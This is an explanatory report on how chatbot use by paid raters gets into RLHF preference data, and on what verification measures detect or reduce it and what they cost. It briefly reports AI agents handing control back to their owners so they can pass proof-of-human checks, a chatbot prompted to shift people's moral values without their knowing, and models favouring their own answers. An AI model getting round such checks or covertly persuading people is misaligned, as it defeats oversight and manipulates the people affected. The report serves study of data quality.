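# Keeping language models out of human preference data: how raters are verified, how well it works and what it costs

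## How human preference data is collected, and how language models get into it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can pick the better of two answers, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. Developers therefore pay people to make thousands of these choices and train the chatbot on them. The recorded choices are called preference data, and the people who make them are called raters, annotators or labelers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, treats the data as a proxy for values too complex to put into a single function.

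A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and select the one it picks. The chatbot's choice is then recorded as the rater's, though the developer paid for a human judgment. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that OpenAI has dismissed several contractors for using AI in this work.

### One comparison, from prompt to chatbot

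*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes in detail how the team collected its published preference data. Each item started from a prompt that somebody had typed to a chatbot. Two different models, out of a set of 17, each wrote one answer. Three to five raters then independently compared the answers on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not call a tie, although they could reject both answers as invalid. Each rater also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. Under the guidelines, raters were to prioritise overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length mostly as a tie-breaker. They could use a search engine to check facts, but they could not use a language model.

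For each item, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most and used their average as the label. They discarded the item if those three lay more than two points apart. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part, and 40,476 comparisons remained after filtering. The filter is sensible, but if three of five raters ask the same chatbot, they will probably agree, and the filter will keep their ratings and drop those of the two people who judged for themselves.

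A reward model turns these choices into something a training run can use. It is a language model with a changed output layer: a prompt and an answer go in, and a single number, the reward, comes out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual formulation. One sample consists of a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label Z, which is 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 if the rater chose y₂. The reward model r scores each answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first:

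P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made.

The next stage doesn't need the raters. The chatbot writes several answers to a new prompt (four, in NVIDIA's runs), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B this way and raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, from 62.4 to 87.0. Its score on another test, MT Bench, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. GPT-4 Turbo graded that test, so a language model's judgment still entered at the evaluation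 stage. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the compared pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, where the labels matter just as much. With either method, training generalizes from raters' choices to answers no rater will ever see.

### Where raters come from

Anthropic's early preference data came largely from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small online tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relied on a core of about 30 people, roughly half from Upwork, a freelancing site, and the rest from Mechanical Turk. Within this core, the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons. Mechanical Turk pays by the task rather than by the hour, so workers have a reason to finish quickly.

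Research panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a standing pool of participants, mainly for academic surveys and experiments, and sell some assurance about who those participants are. Prolific has advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants". Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) quote this promise with some unease in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*.

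Large developers tend to buy preference data from vendors. NVIDIA's English-language raters came from Scale AI, and its multilingual raters came from Translated, a language-services company. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches and much of the early data having to be thrown away. The vendor recruits and supervises the raters, so the buyer sees their ratings but rarely meets them. The choice of vendor may also affect the data. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts while Translated's hedged, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the vendors' training or the difficulty of the prompts.

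The people who work under such contracts have changed since 2022. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate answers after hours, and recent holders of advanced degrees. Developers also hire raters directly. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and a developer might not want a chatbot's opinion on how warm is appropriate. The project also aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

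### How a model gets in

Raters can get help from AI in several ways, and a check that works against one may do nothing against another. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes this useful distinction about surveys, where researchers dispute how common AI agents have become. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which is a reason for caution about the paper's praise of the platforms' defenses, but the distinction doesn't depend on that praise.

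In the simplest case, a person does the task and asks a chatbot for help. On a rating task, this may mean copying the prompt and both answers into another window, which leaves traces on the page, or showing the screen to an app, which may leave none. The rater may use the chatbot only to translate text or tidy up a rationale, or may let it choose the better answer. Experiments on other crowd tasks have found that getting help from chatbots is common.

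A person can also hand the whole task to an AI agent, a program that reads the page, clicks the buttons and types the rationale. The account still belongs to a real person with real documents and a real bank account, so it would pass an identity check. Rilla and colleagues see no sharp line between handing over the task this way and getting ordinary help. An agent can also briefly return control to its owner when a page requires proof that the user is human.

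Running an automated account on a panel without human supervision is much harder. The account has to register, build a credible history, pick up tasks and avoid resembling other accounts run from the same software, which platforms try to detect by comparing devices and behavior across many studies. Completing one survey undetected does not show that an agent could do all this, as Rothschild and colleagues rightly point out, and a vendor that requires a degree and an entrance test presumably makes it harder still. For preference data, the easiest way for a language model to get in is still through a bored rater who has one open in another window.

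Raters can bring a model's judgments into preference data without cheating, because developers sometimes show them those judgments. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model, describes showing raters a reward model's ranking to speed up their work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect people's labels, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Workers who saw the suggestions adopted them heavily, and the distribution of labels moved toward the model's own. They worked no faster but felt more confident. The model also scored far better when graded against these labels than against labels from unassisted people.

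### Raters who already talk to chatbots

A rater who works in a locked room with no devices may still be influenced by chatbots they used over the past year. Rilla and colleagues call such indirect effects "LLM spillover" and describe three forms: people may behave differently because they suspect a model is involved, habits of language and thought may carry over from earlier use, and people may come to regard using a model as normal. Carried-over habits matter most for preference labels, because no check on the task can remove them.

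Some experiments suggest that talking with AI can change people's preferences and judgments. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk with an AI for 28 days, and the share who would choose AI over a human for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The effect was small and concentrated among people whose conversations were personal or open-ended. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a stronger effect when 53 participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot prompted to change their minds. Their judgments shifted in the intended direction and had shifted further two weeks later, though participants remained unaware of the intent. A control chatbot without that instruction produced no change, so the experiment shows that deliberate persuasion can work but offers little evidence about everyday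 use. Neither study had people compare AI answers for pay, so a drift in raters' preferences is plausible but its size is unknown.

If the drift is real, a chatbot trained on people's choices changes what people like, and developers then train the next chatbot on those changed preferences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adds that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, where relationship-seeking chatbots appeal most.

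If language models have changed a rater's taste, the rater's preferences are still their own, and developers presumably want to serve people as they are. That is hard to call contamination in the same sense as copying a model's answer, which leaves the rater's own view out of the data.

### What is wrong with a good label from a model

Developers openly buy model-made labels because they are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

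When a rater secretly copies a chatbot's answers, the buyer pays perhaps a hundred times what the same labels would have cost directly from a model. The kind of error this introduces matters more. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have a lot of noise and little bias, while synthetic data have little noise and a lot of bias. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. Coin flips weaken the signal without biasing it, so more data can make up for them. A rater who copies a chatbot biases the data in the same direction every time, and collecting more data from such raters makes the bias look like consensus.

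Raters who consult language models can make preference data more uniform. Model answers vary less than people's and lean toward Western, educated norms, according to the studies that Rilla and colleagues collect. A dataset with raters from 77 countries can therefore contain rather few points of view if enough of them consult the same two or three chatbots. Language models also tend to favor their own answers and those of models trained to respond like them, which is one reason Wang and colleagues preferred people to GPT-4 as raters. Training a reward model on such labels partly aligns the next chatbot to an earlier one. When the next batch of raters uses that chatbot, the cycle repeats, and faster than it would through gradual changes in people's taste.

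"Model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose diversity and amplify mistakes, is mostly a danger of unfiltered training on a single model's text. Lambert thinks that good filtering, varied sources and some real human data largely avoid it, but undisclosed copying from language models removes the real human data.

A moderate amount of bad data does not ruin a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that between a sixth and a third of labels had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal. The standard accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the damage. These thresholds may not apply to labels copied from a language model, because such labels are not necessarily wrong.

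A more basic objection is that unaided labels may not record raters' values either. In another of Wu's experiments, the researcher secretly swapped people's choices, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often invent an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These findings weaken the case for treating any human label as valuable, but they do little to justify labels copied from a language model, which appear to show what the rater values but don't.

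The case against letting raters use models is weakest when the task asks for facts. In an example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly says Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other says England but gets both details right. Raters should prefer the first because it correctly answers the user's question. A model with a search engine could make this judgment as well as anyone. About half of the rationales in the dataset mention correctness in some form, as do 62% of those for science and mathematics items.

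*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a rater's judgment may carry weight. Raters may act as an extension of the designers, applying the company's policy to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to a say. Coyne is writing about human raters, but the distinction implies that a model could in principle apply a policy or check a fact, provided the developer knew a model was being used and had tested it. A model cannot stand in for a member of the public. Many real comparisons mix these roles, and raters may not know which one the developer has in mind.

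### Four questions for any remedy

Remedies for undisclosed model use range from a clicked promise to a webcam, and four questions help in comparing them.

A check has a detection rate, the share of model-assisted work that it correctly flags, and a false positive rate, the share of honest work that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the form of model use. A choice between two answers, for example, has no prose style, so it gives a check little to examine. The two rates are also misleading unless the reader knows how common model use is. If 100 of 1,000 raters copy from a model, a check that catches 80% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of the other raters will flag 80 copiers and 45 honest people. More than a third of those flagged are therefore honest.

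NVIDIA collected three ratings for each of 40,476 comparisons, or over 120,000 ratings. At that volume, even 50 cents of extra checking per rating adds more than $60,000. The cost of checking also includes delays and good ratings thrown out with the bad.

Asking raters to affirm that the work is their own takes a second and barely intrudes on them. Logging their keystrokes or recording their faces and rooms is much more intrusive, particularly if they work at home for a company they have never dealt with directly.

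Some raters may fail a verification check because they lack the right documents, or because a disability or a second language makes their typing look unusual. Others will refuse to be monitored. Preference data are meant to represent people in general, so a check that removes copied labels by driving away a particular group distorts the data in another way.

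## The Mechanical Turk and Prolific summarization experiments: how common model use was, and what reduced it

The earlier example assumed that 100 of 1,000 raters copy from a model. How much effort a check is worth depends on the real share. In the best-known attempt to measure it, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, paid people on Mechanical Turk and then on Prolific to summarize medical research in the summer of 2023. They estimated how many had used a language model and tried to reduce that number.

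### Forty-six summaries on Mechanical Turk

The task came from a 2019 experiment on how information degrades as people pass it along. Workers read an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and condensed its roughly 400 words to about 100. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, picked this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. It also requires human workers, since machine-written summaries can't show how people lose information. The 2019 experiment had also produced summaries written before ChatGPT existed.

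Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers wrote summaries for $1 each, or about $15 an hour by the team's estimate. The team had 46 summaries after removing duplicates. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. They instead trained their own classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on 128 human summaries from 2019, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries from ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training, and 97% of the time on summaries of abstracts it had never seen. The team attributed this accuracy to how little ChatGPT's summaries vary.

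The classifier gives each summary a probability of being synthetic, so the estimate depends on the cutoff chosen. At a cutoff of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as synthetic. At 98%, 15 did (33%). The range "33–46%" reflects only the choice of cutoff, though people often quote it as a margin of error. The confidence intervals around the two figures run from 20% to 61%, so the study is better evidence that many workers used models than it is for any particular rate.

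The task page also logged keystrokes and pasting, so the team could check the classifier against those records. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries and typed the other five from start to finish. At the stricter cutoff, the classifier labeled all five typed summaries human. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of honest summaries would still clear five in a row about one time in four. Pasting alone is little evidence of model use, because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 pasted summaries that shared hardly any wording with the abstract. The classifier labeled ten of them synthetic, as expected if workers had copied the text from a chatbot.

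### A larger sample on Prolific

A month later, in July, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran two studies of the same task on Prolific. *Communications of the ACM* published them in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

In the first study, 161 workers were paid £9 an hour to write summaries, and the instructions did not mention AI. The team used the classifier's output to estimate the share of summaries written with a language model in three ways. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%, averaging the calibrated probabilities gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4%. The intervals together run from about 26% to 43%. GPTZero's estimate was 28.5%.

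The classifier's labels were again consistent with the logs, which it had no access to. It labeled 55% of summaries synthetic when workers had copied text and 9% when they had not. Some of that 9% may be human-written summaries that the classifier mislabeled, and some may have been retyped from a chatbot's answer on another screen. Copying was also much less common than on Mechanical Turk, where 89% of summaries contained pasted text, compared with 53% of workers copying text here, but the estimates of model use were similar.

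### Asking people not to, and making it harder

For the second study, on 23 July 2023, the team randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. Some workers got no request about AI, some got an indirect request to "summarize the abstract in your own words", and some were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring for it. The team combined each of these conditions with three page designs: one with no restrictions, one that showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't select the text, and one that disabled copying and pasting.

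The table shows the percentage of workers who used a model in each version, which Veselovsky and colleagues estimated by averaging the classifier's probabilities.

| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Indirect request | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct request | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Three of the four measures reduced model use. Averaged across the table, showing the abstract as an image lowered it by between seven and eight percentage points, disabling pasting by about seven, and the direct request by just under six. The indirect request lowered it by about two, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The effects roughly add up, so the best results came from combining the direct request with either the image or disabled pasting, which cut model use from 27.6% to 15.9% or 15.8%, a drop of a little over two fifths. About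 one worker in six still used a model despite being explicitly told not to, warned about monitoring, and given a page that made copying or pasting harder.

Each cell had about 80 workers, so no single estimate is precise. The interval around 27.6% runs from 21.0% to 34.6%. The direct request also combined a prohibition with a threat to check, and the experiment can't be used to determine which of them mattered. An attestation might well reduce model use less if workers don't expect anyone to check.

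The hurdles probably worked by reducing the time that using a model saved. Across the whole experiment, workers who said they had used a model finished in 21.9% less time than the rest. Among workers whose page had a hurdle, the time saving was no longer statistically significant. This is only suggestive, because smaller groups make significance harder to reach, but it is consistent with people using chatbots to finish sooner.

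The true reduction may also be smaller than the measured one, because a worker who cannot paste has to retype the chatbot's answer and may reword it along the way, which makes the text harder for a classifier to recognize. Veselovsky and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a buyer who disables pasting can no longer use it as a sign of model use. A developer therefore has to choose between blocking pasting and monitoring it.

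### What workers admitted afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used an AI tool, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account. They could compare the answers with two signs of model use that are hard to explain otherwise. ChatGPT's website added four blank lines to text copied in a certain way, and some workers pasted those lines in with the summary. Others finished faster than someone reading 400 words a minute and typing 80 could have.

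These signs identified 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a model when asked at the end. Another 31 workers whom the signs had missed also admitted it, so each method misses many of the workers who use a model.

The direct request made self-reports even less reliable. Without a hurdle on the page, it lowered self-reported use from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The exact figure of 3.0% means little because it represents only two or three people, but the request seems to have reduced workers' willingness to admit using a model more than it reduced actual use. If a developer forbids AI use and nearly all raters then say they complied, their answers are weak evidence that they did.

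The two signs can also miss model use on pages that block pasting, because workers can't paste the blank lines there. This partly explains the low figures for those pages (between zero and 2.4%).

Younger workers were more likely to use a model, with a gap of about seven percentage points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. People who often used ChatGPT in daily life were also more likely to use it here. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use on crowd platforms made no detectable difference.

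### Good summaries, and very similar ones

A buyer who checked only quality would have been satisfied with the model-generated summaries. In the 2019 experiment, researchers had marked the words in each abstract that carry essential information, such as who took part and what happened to them. They had found that the share of these words kept in a summary rises with human ratings of its quality. Summaries that the classifier labeled synthetic kept 40.1% of them, compared with 31.2% for those it labeled human. The gap also appeared when the team sorted the summaries by self-report or by the two signs above.

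The synthetic summaries were much more alike, however. On a score that measures how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share in the same order, they averaged 45.6%, against 27.1% for the human ones. Some of this similarity comes from the method, since a classifier trained to spot ChatGPT's habits will select texts that share them. It is still what one would expect if many people put the same question to the same program, and it means that the usual quality control will tend to keep the copied work.

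Directly asking workers not to use AI also reduced the share of key words kept in their summaries by 5.8%. The reduction was similar among summaries classified as human. The researchers guess that honest workers avoided reusing phrases from the abstract in case it looked like cheating. If so, raters who write rationales under a similar warning might also avoid quoting the answers they are judging.

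### What has changed since 2023

All of this fieldwork dates from June and July 2023, and one of the two hurdles, showing the abstract as an image, has since lost most of its effect. ChatGPT became able to read images that September, so workers can now give it a screenshot. Disabling pasting does not stop workers from using an app that reads the screen or an agent that types into the page. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that its estimates will become outdated and advises researchers to adapt their hurdles as models improve.

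*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of surveyed Prolific participants reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This figure describes people's habits across surveys, so it isn't directly comparable with the EPFL team's similar 2023 estimate, which was for the share of answers to one task that involved a model. About a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an account from Stanford's business school.

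Participants most often used AI for help putting their thoughts into words. Many also used it when they found the instructions unclear, a problem developers can fix without monitoring anyone. Those who never used it often called it cheating. Newcomers to Prolific, men, Black participants, Republicans and college graduates were more likely to report using it. If raters differ in the same way, copying from models would remove more of some groups' preferences from the data than of others'.

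*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested persuasion by chatbots, reports a far lower rate. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 92 of the 1,500 participants (6.1%) based on their written opinions and chat messages. This does not show that model use has fallen since 2023, because the study used a different detector and did not adjust for cases the detector missed. The task also gave people less reason to get help, since they could type two sentences about an opinion they already held faster than they could ask a chatbot to write them.

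### What researchers do about it now

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. 100 of them had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, of whom 44 had seen model-written answers in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%.

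The 44% is a share of researchers, so it does not measure how many answers came from a model. People who worry about the problem were probably also more likely to respond. The other 56% may include both researchers with clean data and researchers who never checked. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had no instruction against it.

Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected model use, and 31 of them had taken precautions. Warnings were the most common (21 researchers), followed by attention checks (19), disabled copying and pasting (10) and CAPTCHA tests (6), which ask users to prove they are human. In the Prolific experiment, each hurdle reduced model use slightly more than the direct request did, yet researchers used warnings about twice as often as they disabled copying and pasting. Five of the ten who had expected model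 use but taken no precautions said they did not know what to do.

Most of the 44 relied on their own judgment to recognize model use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually quick completion, each named by 28, and only five had used an automated detector. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analyzed them separately and six left them in (some did more than one). Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay, while 13 took no action against workers. A polished style is weak evidence for refusing to pay someone, particularly when even a purpose-built classifier makes mistakes, and Velutharambath and colleagues are also uneasy about this.

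### From summaries to preference labels

No published study appears to have directly measured how often raters use language models when they choose between two AI answers. The closest work either screens raters without determining how often they use models, or simulates the cheating. For example, *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses real preference comparisons with invented unreliable labelers.

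Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) screened real raters in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had 516 readers from Prolific choose between literary excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, and explain each choice in two or three sentences. They ran the explanations through Pangram and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. This check would have missed a reader who asked a chatbot which excerpt was better and then explained the verdict in their own words. When the AI excerpts came from ordinary prompting, the remaining readers agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce. That is weak evidence against widespread copying of chatbot verdicts, since people who consult the same chatbot ought to agree more.

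In a different labeling task, for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers gave a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. The researchers disabled copying, citing the EPFL work, and still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously pasted. Assignments took two minutes and 20 seconds on average, so keeping a task short does not prevent bad work. The rejected submissions include careless work as well as copied work, so they can't be used to estimate how common model use was.

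*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* argues that model use will spread to multiple-choice questions and most other crowd tasks, because workers earn more by finishing sooner. In the earlier Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues said it was uncertain whether their findings would extend to other tasks. That caution seems right for preference labels. A chatbot can save a worker nearly all of the minutes it takes to write a summary, but a label takes one click, and a rater who doesn't care can click at random faster than they can paste two answers into another window. In the experiment described earlier, showing crowdworkers a model's suggested labels saved them no time, even though the suggestions were already on the page.

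That reasoning holds only if developers don't penalize random clicking. Once a developer scores raters on how well they agree with others, or requires a rationale for each choice, careless raters need answers that look competent. A chatbot can supply those, so the checks could push some raters toward using one. Reading two long answers properly also takes much longer than clicking on one. Model use in preference data is therefore probably lowest when raters only label short answers, and closest to the rates in the summarization experiments when the answers are long and raters have to write.

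If the summarization rates did apply to preference comparisons, reducing the share of raters who copy from a chatbot by two fifths, from 27.6% to 15.9%, would remove almost two thirds of the labels that copiers decide. This assumes that three raters judge each comparison, the majority decides, and everyone who copies gets the same verdict from the same chatbot. Copiers would then hold the majority in about 19% of comparisons at the higher rate and about 7% at the lower rate.

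Developers can use the direct request almost unchanged. It costs nothing and doesn't intrude on or exclude anyone, though raters who use models anyway may stop admitting it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study that collected labels for posts about mental distress, combined such a request with lighter barriers. It restricted access from known agent browsers, let people copy text but recorded it, and threw out the labels for any item from which someone had copied. This preserves evidence of possible model use that would be lost if copying were disabled, but it also discards labels from people who copied a word to look it up.

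The hurdles carry over less well to preference rating. A rater comparing two pieces of code may need to copy and run them, and one checking facts needs to paste names into a search engine, as NVIDIA's guidelines allowed. Disabling copying would make honest raters worse at the comparisons where care matters most. Showing the answers as images would shut out blind raters who depend on screen readers, and it would hardly slow down anyone who can give a current chatbot a screenshot.

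## Recording keystrokes, pasting and window changes: the drone-privacy survey experiments

Recording what people do on a task page, unlike disabling copying, lets honest raters work as usual. A short script in the page logs the time of each key press and click. It also logs when someone copies or pastes, and the text involved. When the person moves to another tab or program, the script records that the page has lost focus, but not what they do elsewhere. The log therefore can't show whether a rater who left for 40 seconds was asking a chatbot which answer is better or doing something unrelated, such as answering the door.

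In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) of the New Jersey Institute of Technology tested how much these records reveal about model use. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy. The standard version took five minutes and paid $1.25. It included multiple-choice questions and open ones, such as what a delivery company should do with footage of your face and license plate. The consent form told participants that the page would record their typing, clicks and mouse movements, and the researchers paid everyone regardless of what the logs showed.

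There were five groups of about 50 people. The table shows the share of each group that Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model.

| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Standard | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes long | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Standard, with a request to avoid AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Standard | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Standard, with pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

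### How the paste rules work

In the four groups that could paste, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, so Xu and Malkin looked for patterns that would be odd for someone writing their own answers.

One rule flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, counting only passages of at least ten words. One would expect this pattern from someone who copied a question into a chatbot and pasted back the answer. The rule did not flag people for looking up a word or running their own answer through a grammar checker. The other rule flagged anyone who pasted at least once per open question, which covers people who gave the chatbot the question in some other way. The log also keeps text that people delete. One participant pasted in "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and removed it before submitting.

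Xu and Malkin also counted anyone who admitted using a model when asked at the end.

Nobody knows how accurate these rules are, which is a big weakness. Xu and Malkin devised them after going through every answer and log by hand, then applied them to the same people. Together with participants' admissions, the rules caught every response the researchers had suspected, but that is to be expected when rules are tested on the data used to devise them. Xu and Malkin had tried to collect known cases in a pilot by randomly assigning some of 88 students to use a model, but the students didn't behave like paid participants at home. The main study therefore doesn't establish the rules' detection rate or false positive rate. When two researchers judged the answers by reading them, they cleared 11 people the rules had flagged and suspected six the rules had not flagged.

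A larger study partly supports the Prolific figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. Its tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer against the keystroke log to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% could not have, despite measures to deter cheating. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern of pasting, but it shows only that the text came from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

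### Four people on Prolific and 41 on Mechanical Turk

The 8% on Prolific is four people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. The groups are small but still large enough to establish the gap with Mechanical Turk, where 41 of 49 participants were flagged. Two of those 41 were flagged only because they admitted it. The 41 accounts may represent fewer than 41 independent people, since two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses.

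Comparing either figure with the EPFL team's 2023 estimates would not show a trend, because the tasks and methods differ. The two platforms produced very different results with the same survey, pay and entry requirements, so a developer could spend a great deal on catching copiers in a bad rater pool and still get worse data than by recruiting elsewhere.

Xu and Malkin expected a longer survey to lead more people to use a model, but they flagged only one person who took it. They flagged nobody in the group they asked to avoid AI, whose members also had to say whether they would comply. Four people against none is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in nine. The much larger EPFL experiment is better evidence of the effect of asking.

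Asking people whether they had used a model was much less useful on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. All five people flagged on Prolific denied it, although the question promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people flagged admitted it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these 19 were clicking at random, which would be a reason to discard their answers anyway.

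### Window changes, clicks and time

Pasting is recorded only when text enters the page. Leaving the page is a more general sign, so Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left it at least as many times as there were open questions. The results matched those from the paste rules and admissions for 79.9% of the 199 participants. Flagging nobody would have matched them for 76.9%, because 153 participants were not suspects.

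A measure called F1 exposes the problem. It combines precision, the share of flagged people who are really users, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when precision and recall are both perfect, and it falls when either is low. The window-change rule scored 0.545. Together with the accuracy figure, this implies that the rule flagged 24 of the 46 suspects and 18 of the 153 others. If 100 of 1,000 raters copied from a model, a check with these rates would flag about 52 copiers and 106 honest raters.

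Mouse clicks did not help distinguish suspects, who clicked 71.8 times on average, from everyone else, who clicked 69.1 times. Xu and Malkin did not analyze mouse movements.

The suspects also took longer, with a median time of 606.5 seconds against 372 for the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. Self-reported model users in the EPFL experiment had finished sooner, but moving a short survey answer between windows may take longer than typing it. Developers who screen out only unusually fast raters could miss most people who use models this way.

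All these comparisons pool the two platforms, but 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. Any difference between suspects and non-suspects may therefore reflect a difference between the platforms rather than chatbot use.

### Dinner guests and red balls

The survey also contained two trap questions with open answers. One asked whom participants would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspects, 16 named someone from science or technology, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Alan Turing came up six times and Leonardo da Vinci five. The other participants mostly chose relatives and friends, or performers such as Taylor Swift. The second question asked the shape of a red ball. "Sphere" or "spherical" was the answer from 80.4% of suspects, while 68.6% of the others said "round" or "a circle". More than two fifths of the suspects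 used more than one word to answer this question, compared with about 6% of the others.

These questions take seconds to answer and aren't intrusive. But a person may sincerely want to have dinner with Alan Turing, and someone mathematically minded may answer "sphere". Such answers are a better reason to check someone's log than to refuse to pay them.

Only 67.4% of the suspects passed the comprehension check, against 90.9% of everyone else. It asked participants to pick the definition of data aggregation from four options after reading a paragraph explaining it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so Xu and Malkin guess that some people let a chatbot write the open answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* offers some support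 for this, because its flagged participants gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, where several questions measure the same thing. Those participants were all on Prolific, so a difference between platforms can't be the reason.

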